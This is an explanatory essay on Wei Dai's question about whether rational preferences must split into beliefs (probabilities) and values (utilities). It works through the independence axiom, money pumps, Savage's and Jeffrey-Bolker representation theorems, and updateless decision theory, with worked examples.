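# Wei Dai's question: is the Bayesian split between beliefs and values fundamental?

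## What did Wei Dai ask, and what must be true of preferences before they can be split?

Expected utility theory is the standard mathematical account of rational choice under uncertainty. It starts from an agent's preference relation, which is the agent's ranking of its options, and describes that ranking with two functions. A probability function gives the weight the agent puts on each way the world might be, and a utility function gives how good each outcome is for the agent. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. On this account, a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. Most people who use the theory read the probabilities as the agent's beliefs and the utilities as its values.

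Holden Karnofsky's *Bayesian Mindset* (2021) gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10 and refunds $500 of airfare if the traveller cancels. The traveller thinks there is a 1% chance of cancelling. If dollars stand in for utility, the policy is worth 1% of $500, or $5, so the traveller should not buy it. Suppose that two other travellers do buy it. Ann thinks the chance of cancelling is 3%, which makes the policy worth $15 to her. Ben agrees that the chance is 1%, but losing the airfare would leave him short of rent, which he considers as bad as losing $1,500, so the policy is also worth $15 to him.

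Ann and Ben make the same purchase, yet we would argue with them differently. We might show Ann the cancellation figures and tell her she is wrong, but hardly anyone would tell Ben he is wrong about how much he minds. Karnofsky builds on this difference, arguing that evidence and track records can settle a dispute over probabilities, while a dispute over values can at best be made explicit.

In October 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, asked on the discussion forum LessWrong why preferences should be divided into beliefs and values (Dai 2009, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*). A proposal about artificial intelligence prompted the question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had suggested that a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better, which he called Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). Such an AI would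 replace people's mistaken beliefs with correct ones but treat their values with far more respect. This presupposes that one can tell which part of a person's preferences is belief. When a commenter replied that how we describe preferences makes no difference to behaviour, Dai answered that this, if true, looked like an argument against CEV.

Beliefs and values correspond roughly to probabilities and utilities, so Dai recast his puzzle as a question about why expected utility maximization approximates human decision making. He asked first why our preferences have this mathematical structure, and second why we describe the structure with one probability function and one utility function, when Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong writer, had pointed out that two probability functions would work as well. Dai wondered whether the split might be an accident of the environment in which humans evolved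 rather than a general feature of rational minds. He wrote, "I don't claim that this is true or even likely here," but he complained that nobody understood the matter well enough to say that it was false, and why.

### Independence and the fruit boxes

A representation theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s gives a fairly definite answer to the question about structure. If an agent's preferences over gambles obey four axioms, then some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two gambles. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers *p* to *q* and *q* to *r* also prefer *p* to *r*. Continuity excludes sudden jumps in preference as the odds shift. The fourth axiom is independence, which *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a computer-checked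 proof of the theorem, describes as often the most controversial.

Independence applies to any gambles *p*, *q* and *r* and any number α between 0 and 1. If an agent prefers *p* to *q*, it must also prefer α*p* + (1−α)*r* to α*q* + (1−α)*r*, where α*p* + (1−α)*r* means playing *p* with probability α and *r* otherwise. Both mixtures give the same chance of playing *r*, so *r* should not affect which one the agent prefers. Dai put the axiom in terms of possible worlds, saying that what you prefer to happen in one world does not depend on what happens in the others. If A and B are two things that might happen in one world, and C and D are two things that might happen in another, then an agent who prefers A&C to B&C must also prefer A&D to B&D.

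Averaging needs this because expected utility gives A, B, C and D each a number (its utility times the probability of its world) and adds the numbers up. If A&C beats B&C, then A's number exceeds B's, since C's number appears on both sides. A&D must then beat B&D as well, so no assignment of numbers fits an agent who prefers A&C to B&C but B&D to A&D.

In the comments Dai gave an example with fruit. You may choose one of three boxes. Two are transparent and free, and hold an apple and an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds whichever fruit a coin flip has selected. Let A and B be getting an apple or an orange if the coin lands heads, and C and D getting an apple or an orange if it lands tails. With one more opaque box, which reverses the coin's instructions, the possibilities are these:

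| Box | Heads | Tails | In letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple box (transparent) | apple | apple | A&C |
| Orange box (transparent) | orange | orange | B&D |
| Coin box (opaque) | apple | orange | A&D |
| Reversed coin box (opaque) | orange | apple | B&C |

Dai first held that an expected utility maximizer never has a reason to pay for the coin box, whatever its probabilities and utilities. This is true if each fruit is worth the same on heads as on tails, because the value of the coin box is then an average of the two fruits' values, and an average cannot exceed the larger value.

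He then noticed a slip. Independence allows a fruit's worth to vary with the coin. Suppose an apple is worth 3 on heads and 1 on tails, an orange is worth 1 on heads and 3 on tails, and the coin is fair. The coin box is worth 3 on average, each transparent box 2, and the reversed coin box 1. This agent should pay the penny, and it breaks no axiom, because it prefers the apple on heads whatever happens on tails. Independence does exclude preferring *both* opaque boxes to the transparent ones. An agent who ranks A&D above B&D prefers the apple on heads, while an agent who ranks B&C above A&C prefers the orange on heads, and one agent cannot do both while treating the worlds separately. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had already proposed on LessWrong, allows such an agent.

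The independence axiom applies only across possible worlds, of which at most one will turn out to be actual. It allows preferences about how things go together within a world. One commenter offered games consoles as a counterexample to the axiom, because a Nintendo is better than a PlayStation if you have a Nintendo game, and worse if you have a PlayStation game. Dai replied that the console and the game belong to the same world, so a utility function can value them as a package.

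People do break it, though, and predictably. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known case in 1953. Offered a choice between a certain €1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered a choice between an 11% chance of €1 million and a 10% chance of €5 million, most take the chance of €5 million. If *u* is utility, the first choice implies that *u*(1 million) exceeds 0.89 *u*(1 million) + 0.10 *u*(5 million) + 0.01 *u*(0). Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1 million) from both sides leaves 0.11 *u*(1 million) greater than 0.10 *u*(5 million) + 0.01 *u*(0). The second choice implies the opposite.

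Dai therefore needed the qualification when he wrote that our preferences satisfy Independence "at least approximately". He thought even the approximate fit needed explaining. A commenter suggested that people treat events as separate because they cannot work out how those events bear on one another. Dai objected that a pseudorandom number generator could produce preferences that contain little information and also show little independence, so a lack of information would not by itself produce independence.

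### Money pumps

Perhaps the structure is there because an agent without it would end up worse off. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the standard form of this defence. To show that rationality requires some pattern of preference, one shows that an agent who lacks the pattern would in some situation pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it faced. His opening example is an academic with circular preferences, who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. The academic starts with an offer of the full professorship and pays the dean $20 for each move to a preferred contract. After three moves, the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer.

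An agent can violate Independence without having circular preferences, so a money pump has to exploit that agent differently. Ihor Kendiukhov (2026) describes the mechanism in *On The Independence Axiom*, and Allais's sums of money can illustrate it. Suppose Clara prefers a certain €1 million to a ten-in-eleven chance of €5 million. She also prefers a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million.

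1. Clara holds a ticket that pays €1 million if a draw with an 11% chance of success comes up.
2. For €1, a dealer offers to replace it with a ticket that gives her, on the same draw, a ten-in-eleven chance of €5 million. Overall that is a 10% chance of €5 million, which she prefers, so she pays.
3. The draw comes up. Clara now faces a ten-in-eleven chance of €5 million, and the dealer offers her a certain million in its place for another €1. She prefers the certain million, and pays again.

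She ends up with what her original ticket would have given her, minus €2. If the draw had failed, she would have won nothing and lost €1. Either way, she would have been better off if she had turned the dealer away.

Dai knew of an argument of this kind from Yudkowsky and did not think it succeeded. It seemed to him to assume an agent who violates Independence but still tries to maximize expected utility, and he did not find it surprising that such an agent would be inconsistent. He thought that only an agent with circular preferences can be money-pumped, and that transitive preferences can violate Independence. He was certainly right about the second point. Suppose someone scores each gamble by its average payoff and adds a bonus of €1 million if the gamble cannot leave them with nothing. This person makes both of the popular choices in Allais's problem, and so violates Independence, but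 their ranking is transitive because it follows numerical scores. *Money pumping*, a LessWrong post, supports Dai's first point within limits. It proves that an agent with complete and continuous preferences is immune to what the post defines as a strong money pump, a closed circle of trades, exactly when those preferences are transitive.

That proof does not cover Clara's case, because her preferences do not form a circle at any single moment. She loses money because a draw takes place between the trades, and her ranking of what is left of the tickets after the draw does not match her ranking of the tickets before it. Showing that she is irrational requires a further assumption about how an agent's preferences before an event should line up with its choices after it.

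### The debate of 2026

Kendiukhov examined those assumptions in a LessWrong post in March 2026. The post compared Independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, an axiom that geometers tried for centuries to prove and eventually learned to do without. Kendiukhov argued that the strongest case for Independence comes from the economist Peter Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988), which relies on two properties. An agent has *dynamic consistency* if at each later point it follows the plan it made at the start. It satisfies *consequentialism* (unrelated to the ethical doctrine) if its choice at any point depends only on what can still happen.

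Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together imply Independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B when nothing else is at stake. By consequentialism, it will choose A over B once the draw has come up, whatever it would have received if the draw had failed. By dynamic consistency, its plan beforehand must match what it will then do. So it must plan to choose A whatever lies on the other branch, as Independence requires.

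Kendiukhov accepted the derivation but denied that it settles anything, because an agent can keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. He took the idea from the philosopher Edward McClennen, who called it resolute choice. A resolute agent considers the whole tree of possibilities, picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. A resolute Clara swaps her ticket for the chance at €5 million, and when the draw comes up and the dealer offers the certain million, she declines. The dealer makes only €1, on a trade that she wanted.

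Kendiukhov at first offered sophisticated choice as another way out. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and plans around it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that such an agent can still pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose Clara already holds the €5 million ticket and knows that, if the draw comes up, the dealer will offer her a guaranteed €1 million in exchange. She foresees that she would accept, which makes her ticket in effect an 11% chance of €1 million. Today she likes that less than a 10% chance of €5 million, so she pays the dealer €1 to withdraw the offer. She could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing the offer when it came. Kendiukhov conceded the point and added a note to his post.

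Thornley raised an objection from Gustafsson to the remaining option, resolute choice. If Clara still prefers the certain million when she turns it down after the draw has come up, she is acting against her own preference at the moment of choice, which looks irrational. If she no longer prefers it, her preferences have changed, and that does not defend the ones she started with. Another commenter made a similar complaint: a resolute agent gives up money it could have had, which was what was supposed to be wrong with money pumps.

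Kendiukhov replied that his agent's preferences were about the whole course of events from the beginning, so nothing changes when the draw comes up. This answers the dilemma, but it requires Clara to keep giving weight to a branch on which the draw failed, even after she has seen it succeed. The disagreement is over whether a rational agent may do that. Kendiukhov quotes the decision theorist Scott Garrabrant, who holds that every known argument for utility assumes that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once its observations have excluded them. Even an agent that goes on caring may satisfy the axiom in its ranking of complete policies. Kendiukhov granted this to another commenter, and said he objected to the axiom as economists apply it to individual gambles.

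His main example of a rational agent that violates Independence is less convincing. It is an agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth, and it comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to your wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a round, but one head and one tail together leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, so someone who keeps staking everything will almost surely be ruined. A growth maximizer refuses to do this. But a commenter pointed out that an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of wealth also refuses, and it obeys Independence by construction. Kendiukhov answered that the two agents behave differently when gains add up instead of compounding, because his agent then becomes indifferent to risk. The commenter replied that an agent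 indifferent to risk would accept large bets that could ruin it, which seems at odds with pursuing growth.

The axiom can also be reconciled with the Allais choices without calling anybody irrational. Thornley observed that missing out on a nearly certain million may bring a special disappointment, and that getting nothing with disappointment is a different outcome from just getting nothing. On that description, the popular choices do not violate Independence. Kendiukhov objected that with enough redescription no behaviour could violate the axiom, which would then give no guidance on how to choose. Gustafsson limits redescription by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule is reasonable, but applying it requires already knowing what it is rational to care about.

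Even if one accepts Independence, it is not enough to give an agent beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the odds of each gamble as given, as with dice, and derives only the utilities. Hammond's framework also covers events without stated odds, and for those he needs another premise. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum that Hammond endorsed, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, lists this premise as state-independence, which says that if the state of the world makes no difference to what you receive, it should make no difference to your choice. Dai had assumed almost the same thing about the apple and the orange before he noticed his mistake.

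## Can the same preferences be split in more than one way?

The same preferences can be split in more than one way in two of the main versions of expected utility theory, for different reasons. In 1954, the American statistician Leonard Savage published a theory that derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's choices. It yields a single probability function only because Savage, like Hammond, assumes state-independence, meaning that an outcome is worth the same whichever state of the world it occurs in. In 1965, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a rival theory in which agents rank events instead of acts. Jeffrey's theory usually allows several probability functions for the same preferences, even if we accept state-independence.

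### Savage's theorem

In Savage's theory, an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella leads to a soaking if it rains and a very pleasant walk if it is sunny. The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)). Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts obeys his axioms, it matches the ranking by expected utility for exactly one probability function P and a utility function *u* that is unique except for its zero point and unit.

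The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses a coin toss to show how choices can reveal beliefs. If you can bet on either heads or tails to win the same prize, and you choose heads, that suggests you think heads is more likely. The inference is sound only if the prize is worth as much to you when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails.

In Savage's formula, the utility *u* depends on the outcome and not on the state. If we let utility vary with the state, the preferences no longer determine a unique probability function. We can replace P with any other probability function Q that gives every state a positive probability, if we also multiply the utilities in each state by P(*s*)/Q(*s*). Each term of the sum is then Q(*s*) × [P(*s*)/Q(*s*)] × *u*(*f*(*s*)), which equals the original P(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*)). Every act keeps its expected utility, so the preferences between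 acts stay the same.

Suppose a walker assigns probability 0.2 to rain and 0.8 to sun, and we want to change both to 0.5. To keep the walker's preferences the same, we must multiply utilities in rain by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and utilities in sun by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

| | Rain | Sun | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Utility without umbrella | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Utility with umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
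| New probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility without umbrella | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Utility with umbrella | 2.4 | 9.6 | 6 |

On the original split, the walker leaves the umbrella at home because they think it will probably be sunny. On the new one, the walker thinks rain and sun are equally likely but gives the same outcome four times as much weight in sun as in rain. We could not tell from any choice the walker makes which description is right.

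A similar method is common in finance. An investor may think a crash unlikely, yet value an extra dollar more in a crash than in a boom. Traders who price derivatives instead treat a dollar as equally valuable in both cases and raise the probability of the crash to compensate. They calculate with the resulting probabilities, called the risk-neutral measure, as they would with any others, although they are not forecasts.

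### Mr. Smith's bets

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, considers whether anyone can check that an agent's utilities are state-independent, using a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Savage in a letter. Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Smith is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she would like to know how he rates her chances, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. However, his wife's death would change Smith, and Baccelli works through several ways it might do so.

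Some of them would show in his bets. If Smith would become more cautious with money as a widower, the size of the stakes can change which event he prefers to bet on, which violates one of Savage's axioms. If he would become ascetic and prefer less money to more, he violates another. Dai's buyer of the coin box prefers apples if the coin lands heads and oranges if it lands tails, and this would also show in his choices.

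But suppose that failure would only make Smith downhearted, so that he would enjoy each dollar half as much. He thinks the operation is as likely to succeed as to fail. A $100 bet on success is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on failure is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. His choices obey all of Savage's axioms, but a man who valued money equally in both cases and gave success a probability of two thirds would make the same choices. Savage's method therefore assigns Smith a probability of two thirds. If failure would devastate him so much that money meant nothing to him, the method implies that he is certain of success. Baccelli concludes that even choices that obey all the axioms establish very little about belief. If an agent's choices show that it matters to them what they receive in some event, we can infer only that they give that event a probability above zero.

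Nau (2006) agrees in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, calling the attribution of state-independent utilities "ultimately arbitrary and untestable". An agent who cares twice as much about what happens in one state makes the same choices as an agent who thinks that state is twice as likely relative to the other states.

Savage replied that such cases are badly described. In his view, Smith is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed", not between sums of money, and an outcome described so fully cannot change its value from state to state. Baccelli raises two objections. First, Savage's theory requires a ranking of every assignment of outcomes to states, so Smith would have to say how much he would like to receive "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in a state where it has failed. Second, the reply makes state-dependent utility impossible by definition, whereas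 economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

One could also leave the two factors unseparated. Some economists work only with their product, a single number for each outcome in each state, which is enough to predict much of what people do. Baccelli grants this, but the product doesn't help Mrs. Smith, who wanted her husband's opinion, not a forecast of his bets.

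He prefers a method due to the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler. They would ask Smith to rank imaginary lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with all the odds stated. Since the odds are given, his answers don't depend on his own beliefs and show how much he values money in each state. Dividing these utilities out of his ordinary preferences leaves his probabilities. The devastated Smith remains a problem, because the method would have to divide by zero. Many of the rankings also correspond to no possible choice, so the method relies on evidence that actual choices do not contain. For example, nobody with one fixed opinion about his wife's chances ever chooses between a lottery in which she will probably live and one in which she will probably die.

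### Ranking events

Jeffrey's theory has no separate states and outcomes. Its agents rank events, roughly by how welcome the news of each would be. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) gives the example of Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal. She prefers news of acceptance to news that the editors want a revision, and prefers either to news of rejection. She can also compare less specific events, such as "accepted or rejected" or "Alice is handling the paper".

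The expected utility of an event A is the average utility of the possibilities *x* in it, weighted by their probabilities. To get the average, one adds up *p*(*x*) × *u*(*x*) for every *x* in A and divides by the sum of the *p*(*x*), which is the probability of A. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this can be written more simply. Define *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × *u*(*x*), and let Q(A) be the sum of *q* over A, just as P(A) is the sum of *p*. Then

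EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A).

Nesov tentatively called Q "shouldness". With finitely many possibilities, one can always choose the zero point of utility so that every *u*(*x*) is positive, and the unit so that the *q*(*x*) add up to 1. Q then obeys all the laws of probability. One can also update Q on evidence by the same rule as P, and the ratio of the updated measures still ranks events correctly. Dai's question mentioned this description with two probability functions.

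Once preferences are written as a ratio, one can mix the two measures. Nesov's new pair is

*p′* = α*p* + (1−β)*q* and *q′* = β*q* + (1−α)*p*.

If U is the old expected utility of an event, its new one is U′ = (βU + 1 − α) / ((1−β)U + α). Subtracting the new value of B from the new value of A gives

U′(A) − U′(B) = (α + β − 1)(U(A) − U(B)) / D,

where D is the product of the two denominators and is positive as long as the new probabilities are. The ranking therefore survives exactly when α + β is greater than 1. Nesov's post prints the condition as α > β, which does not suit this formula. With α = β = 0.8 the ranking survives although α is not greater than β, and with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 it is reversed although α is greater. The printed condition is correct for a slightly different pair, *p′* = α*p* + (1−α)*q* and *q′* = β*p* + (1−β)*q*, so the error is probably a slip in notation.

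The general result is much older. The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave Jeffrey's theory its axioms, and his *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) stated that a fitting pair of measures exists and how far it is unique. Broome's *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990) gives the theorem in full. Two pairs, (*p*, *q*) and (*p′*, *q′*), represent the same preferences if and only if *q′* = *aq* + *bp* and *p′* = *cq* + *dp*, where *ad* − *bc* is greater than 0 and every possible event keeps a positive probability. The new probabilities must also add up to 1, though the ranking of events does not depend on that.

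We can apply such a change to Eve using numbers from Samet and Schmeidler. Suppose she thinks rejection, revision and acceptance are equally likely, and gives them utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Now let *p′* = *p*/2 + *q* and *q′* = 3*q*/2. The probabilities become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the utilities become 0, 3/4 and 1. Before the change, "accepted or rejected" was worth 1/2, the same as a revision. After it, "accepted or rejected" is worth (1/6 × 0 + 1/2 × 1) / (2/3) = 3/4, again the same as a revision. All her other comparisons also stay the same.

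The second Eve is more optimistic, because she thinks acceptance is three times as likely as rejection. She is also more easily contented, because a revision gives her three quarters of the utility that acceptance would. Samet and Schmeidler prove that all the probability functions that fit the preferences of an agent like Eve can be ordered from least to most optimistic, and that a more optimistic function always requires her to be more easily contented if her preferences are to stay the same.

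Eve has much less freedom than the walker had. In Savage's framework, once utility may vary with the state, any positive probabilities can fit the same preferences. Eve's probabilities can shift only between events that she likes to different degrees. If she does not care who handles an accepted paper, every split gives the same probability that Alice handled it, given acceptance. The shifts are still substantial. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, observe that in Jeffrey's framework two different probability functions that fit the same preferences must rank at least one pair of propositions differently by probability.

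### The two paths

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, describes a geometrical version of this, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each event is an arrow from the origin, with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and its shouldness Q as the vertical one. The arrow's slope, Q/P, is the event's expected utility, so the agent prefers events with steeper arrows. Adding the arrows of two mutually exclusive events gives the arrow for their combination. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes each event's P and Q but keeps the events in the same order of preference. Demski calls this a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation.

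In his example, an agent can take a left path or a right path and may be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (utility 1) and the right path to badlands full of bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a fairly nice village (0.5) and the left path to a nasty swamp (−0.5). The agent gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. A 30-degree anticlockwise rotation replaces P with 0.87P − 0.5Q, and Q with 0.5P + 0.87Q.

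| Event | P before | Q before | Utility before | P after | Q after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 3.73 |
| Left path in Right World | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Right path in Left World | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Right path in Right World | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.51 |
| Left path overall | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
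| Right path overall | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

The agent goes left both before and after the change. The new probabilities add up to 0.87 instead of 1, but dividing them all by 0.87 would fix that without affecting the ranking.

But the new beliefs are very strange. Before the rotation, the choice of path gave no information about the world. Afterwards, the probability of being in Left World is about 25% if the agent goes left (0.09 out of 0.37) and about 69% if it goes right. An agent with these beliefs would think that heading for the golden city made the city less likely to be there. The utilities compensate, because the gap in utility between the two paths in Left World has grown from 2 to 4. Demski said he had no intuitive account of what such an agent would be thinking, and had not expected this result until he worked out the numbers.

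### How far the split can move

An agent's preferences still limit which beliefs it can be said to have, even if utilities are fitted afterwards. Nesov gave an example with three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*, which an agent prefers in that order. If they are equally likely, then "*a* or *c*" is worth the average of *u*(*a*) and *u*(*c*), which must exceed the average of *u*(*b*) and *u*(*c*). So an agent who ranks "*b* or *c*" above "*a* or *c*" cannot think the three equally likely, whatever its utilities. Other probabilities do fit this agent. Suppose *a* has probability 0.1 and utility 3, *b* has probability 0.45 and utility 2, and *c* has probability 0.45 and utility 0. Then "*a* or *c*" is worth about 0.55, because it will most likely turn out to be *c*, and "*b* or *c*" is worth 1. Preferences therefore carry information about probabilities, and Nesov concluded that choosing a probability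 function already settles part of what the agent prefers.

The requirement that probabilities stay positive sets another limit. In the example of the two paths, the rotation must be less than 45 degrees in either direction. At 45 degrees anticlockwise, reaching the golden city would have probability zero. The higher an agent's utilities go, the less room there is to rotate anticlockwise, and the lower they go, the less room there is to rotate clockwise. If utilities are unbounded both above and below, no rotation is possible. In Broome's algebra, *c*U + *d* must be positive for every event, which forces *c* to be 0 when U is unbounded in both directions. The probabilities are then unique, and the utilities are fixed except for zero point and unit.

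It would be hard to rely on this for a real agent, since no finite record of preferences could show that its utilities are unlimited in both directions. Broome notes that Jeffrey found a condition on preferences that is equivalent to having such utilities, but calls the condition intuitively opaque. A utility function that is unlimited in only one direction doesn't reflect anything deep about the agent either, because a different split of the same preferences gives one that is limited in both.

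### Redescription and real beliefs

A commenter on Nesov's post objected that he had shown nothing about ordinary probability. In the commenter's view, he had only defined a new quantity that depends on utility and called it probability because it obeys the same mathematics. Nesov himself had introduced the idea as a simple transformation of a standard formula. The objection is easy to see in the example of the two paths, where most people would say that the agent's real beliefs are the ones in which choosing a path doesn't affect the odds of being in Left World. Demski accepted that the rotated beliefs are weird, but replied that they follow from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. He considers it cheating to adopt axioms that make the rotation impossible, as Savage's do.

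This charge is partly right. Savage requires states whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent does. In Demski's example, that requirement alone rules out every rotation except zero, because any other rotation makes the path evidence about the world. But invoking the requirement relies on the belief that the path and the world are unconnected, and the question was which numbers are the agent's beliefs.

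Savage's theory also requires many more preferences. Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, explains that it determines probabilities more tightly because agents must rank arbitrary combinations of states and outcomes, including causally impossible ones, such as fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that defends Jeffrey's framework, objects that a theory should not force agents to rank what they are certain cannot happen. Samet and Schmeidler recover a unique split much as Savage does, by comparing Eve's rankings across many acts, and they also assign utilities to outcomes regardless of the state.

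Even a unique split might not describe anyone's mind. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller without being one. A representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences match those of some possible expected utility maximizer. If Sherlock Holmes kept his preferences but acquired Moriarty's beliefs and values, the theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before. We need a further premise to identify those probabilities with his actual beliefs, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is poorly supported as an empirical claim. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries but not to save the same $10 on a computer that costs $2,295, and it is hard to explain this as maximizing anything they value. We can always define their utilities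 so that whatever they do maximizes expected utility, but utility is then just what remains of preference once belief is taken out, and no longer the notion of desire we wanted to measure.

Their objection is about what preferences can prove. People may still have beliefs that we could find out about in some other way. In *Measurement of Subjective Probability*, the philosopher Edward Elliott distinguishes methods that measure belief through choice from those that use relations among beliefs themselves, such as being more confident of one thing than of another. Using the second kind of method, we could ask Eve whether she thinks acceptance is more likely than rejection or only as likely, and her answer would rule out at least one of the two splits.

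## Can a rational agent do without beliefs about which world is real?

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai proposed in August 2009, describes agents that need no beliefs about which possible world is real, though they do need beliefs about mathematics. UDT arose partly from a doubt about Independence.

### Two copies and three buttons

The doubt concerned indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world rather than what the world is like. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), Dai imagines that someone copies you in your sleep. You and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Since the two of you will reason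 alike and press the same button, you should press C.

The Independence axiom is meant for possible worlds, of which at most one is actual, but here both rooms are actual. If we treat "I am the original" as an ordinary possibility with a probability of one half, button C becomes a gamble between what A gives and what B gives, and Independence implies that C can't be better than both A and B. But whether you want vaccine A depends on what your copy is getting, so "I get vaccine A" has no utility of its own. If you instead evaluate what happens to both of you together, each button has the same result whichever room you are in, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the choice.

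Nesov replied that the problem also arises without copies. Suppose a fair coin decides whether agent A or agent B will exist. Whichever one exists can produce either one unit of what it wants or three units of what the other would have wanted. If each would serve itself, the expected output before the flip is half a unit of what A wants and half a unit of what B wants. If each would serve the other, it is one and a half units of each. Nesov concluded that agents should choose whole strategies, covering every situation they might be in, instead of judging actions one at a time. In a 2026 comment on Kendiukhov's post about Independence, Dai said that this exchange had informed UDT, which he wrote up two months after the exchange.

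### How UDT works

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as an algorithm, S. Its input, X, contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must return an output, Y.

1. The agent has a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each one describes a way the universe might be, in the form of a computer program, and some of them run S as a part.
2. Running a program produces an execution history, which is everything that happens in that world. A vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩ gives one history for each program.
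3. The agent's utility function assigns a number to each whole vector, so the agent can have preferences about how events in different worlds go together.
4. For each output it might return, the agent works out how the programs would then run. It cannot foresee all the consequences of its own code, so it ends up with a probability for each vector. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies these probabilities, and left open how it would work.
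5. The agent multiplies each vector's utility by its probability, adds up the results, and returns the output with the highest total.

A Bayesian agent would first use X to rule out worlds, setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. A UDT agent skips this step. It can ignore worlds where its output makes no difference, but only because they do not affect its comparison of outputs.

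The two kinds of agent often behave alike. In one of Dai's examples, an AI draws balls from an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, it states the probability of red and is scored on accuracy. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of draws is to state the proportion of red balls remaining. That is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, the same probabilities a Bayesian would give.

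They differ when an agent's action in one world affects what happens in another. In counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov had posed earlier in 2009, a being called Omega that is good at predicting choices flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100.

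| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse if asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

These figures assume that Omega always predicts correctly, but the agent should pay even if Omega is much less accurate. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance that Omega predicts payment gains the agent $50 on average. The agent should therefore pay if doing so raises that chance by more than one percentage point.

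Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates compares losing $0 with losing $100 and refuses to pay. A UDT agent that has seen the same result pays. One commenter protested that the game is over by then, and that giving up $100 cannot gain anything in another branch. After heads, paying does leave the agent $100 poorer. But the case for paying rests on the policy's average payoff, measured from before the flip, so the two sides are judging the same payment from different points in time. This is the same disagreement as the one over Clara's resolute choice.

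### The fruit boxes again

The agent in the mugging satisfies Independence between worlds. It values each pair of outcomes at half its balance after heads plus half its balance after tails, so the weights of one half look just like probabilities. Dai pointed out that whenever an agent's preferences about each program are independent of what happens in the others, one can describe those preferences with a probability distribution over programs and a utility function over histories.

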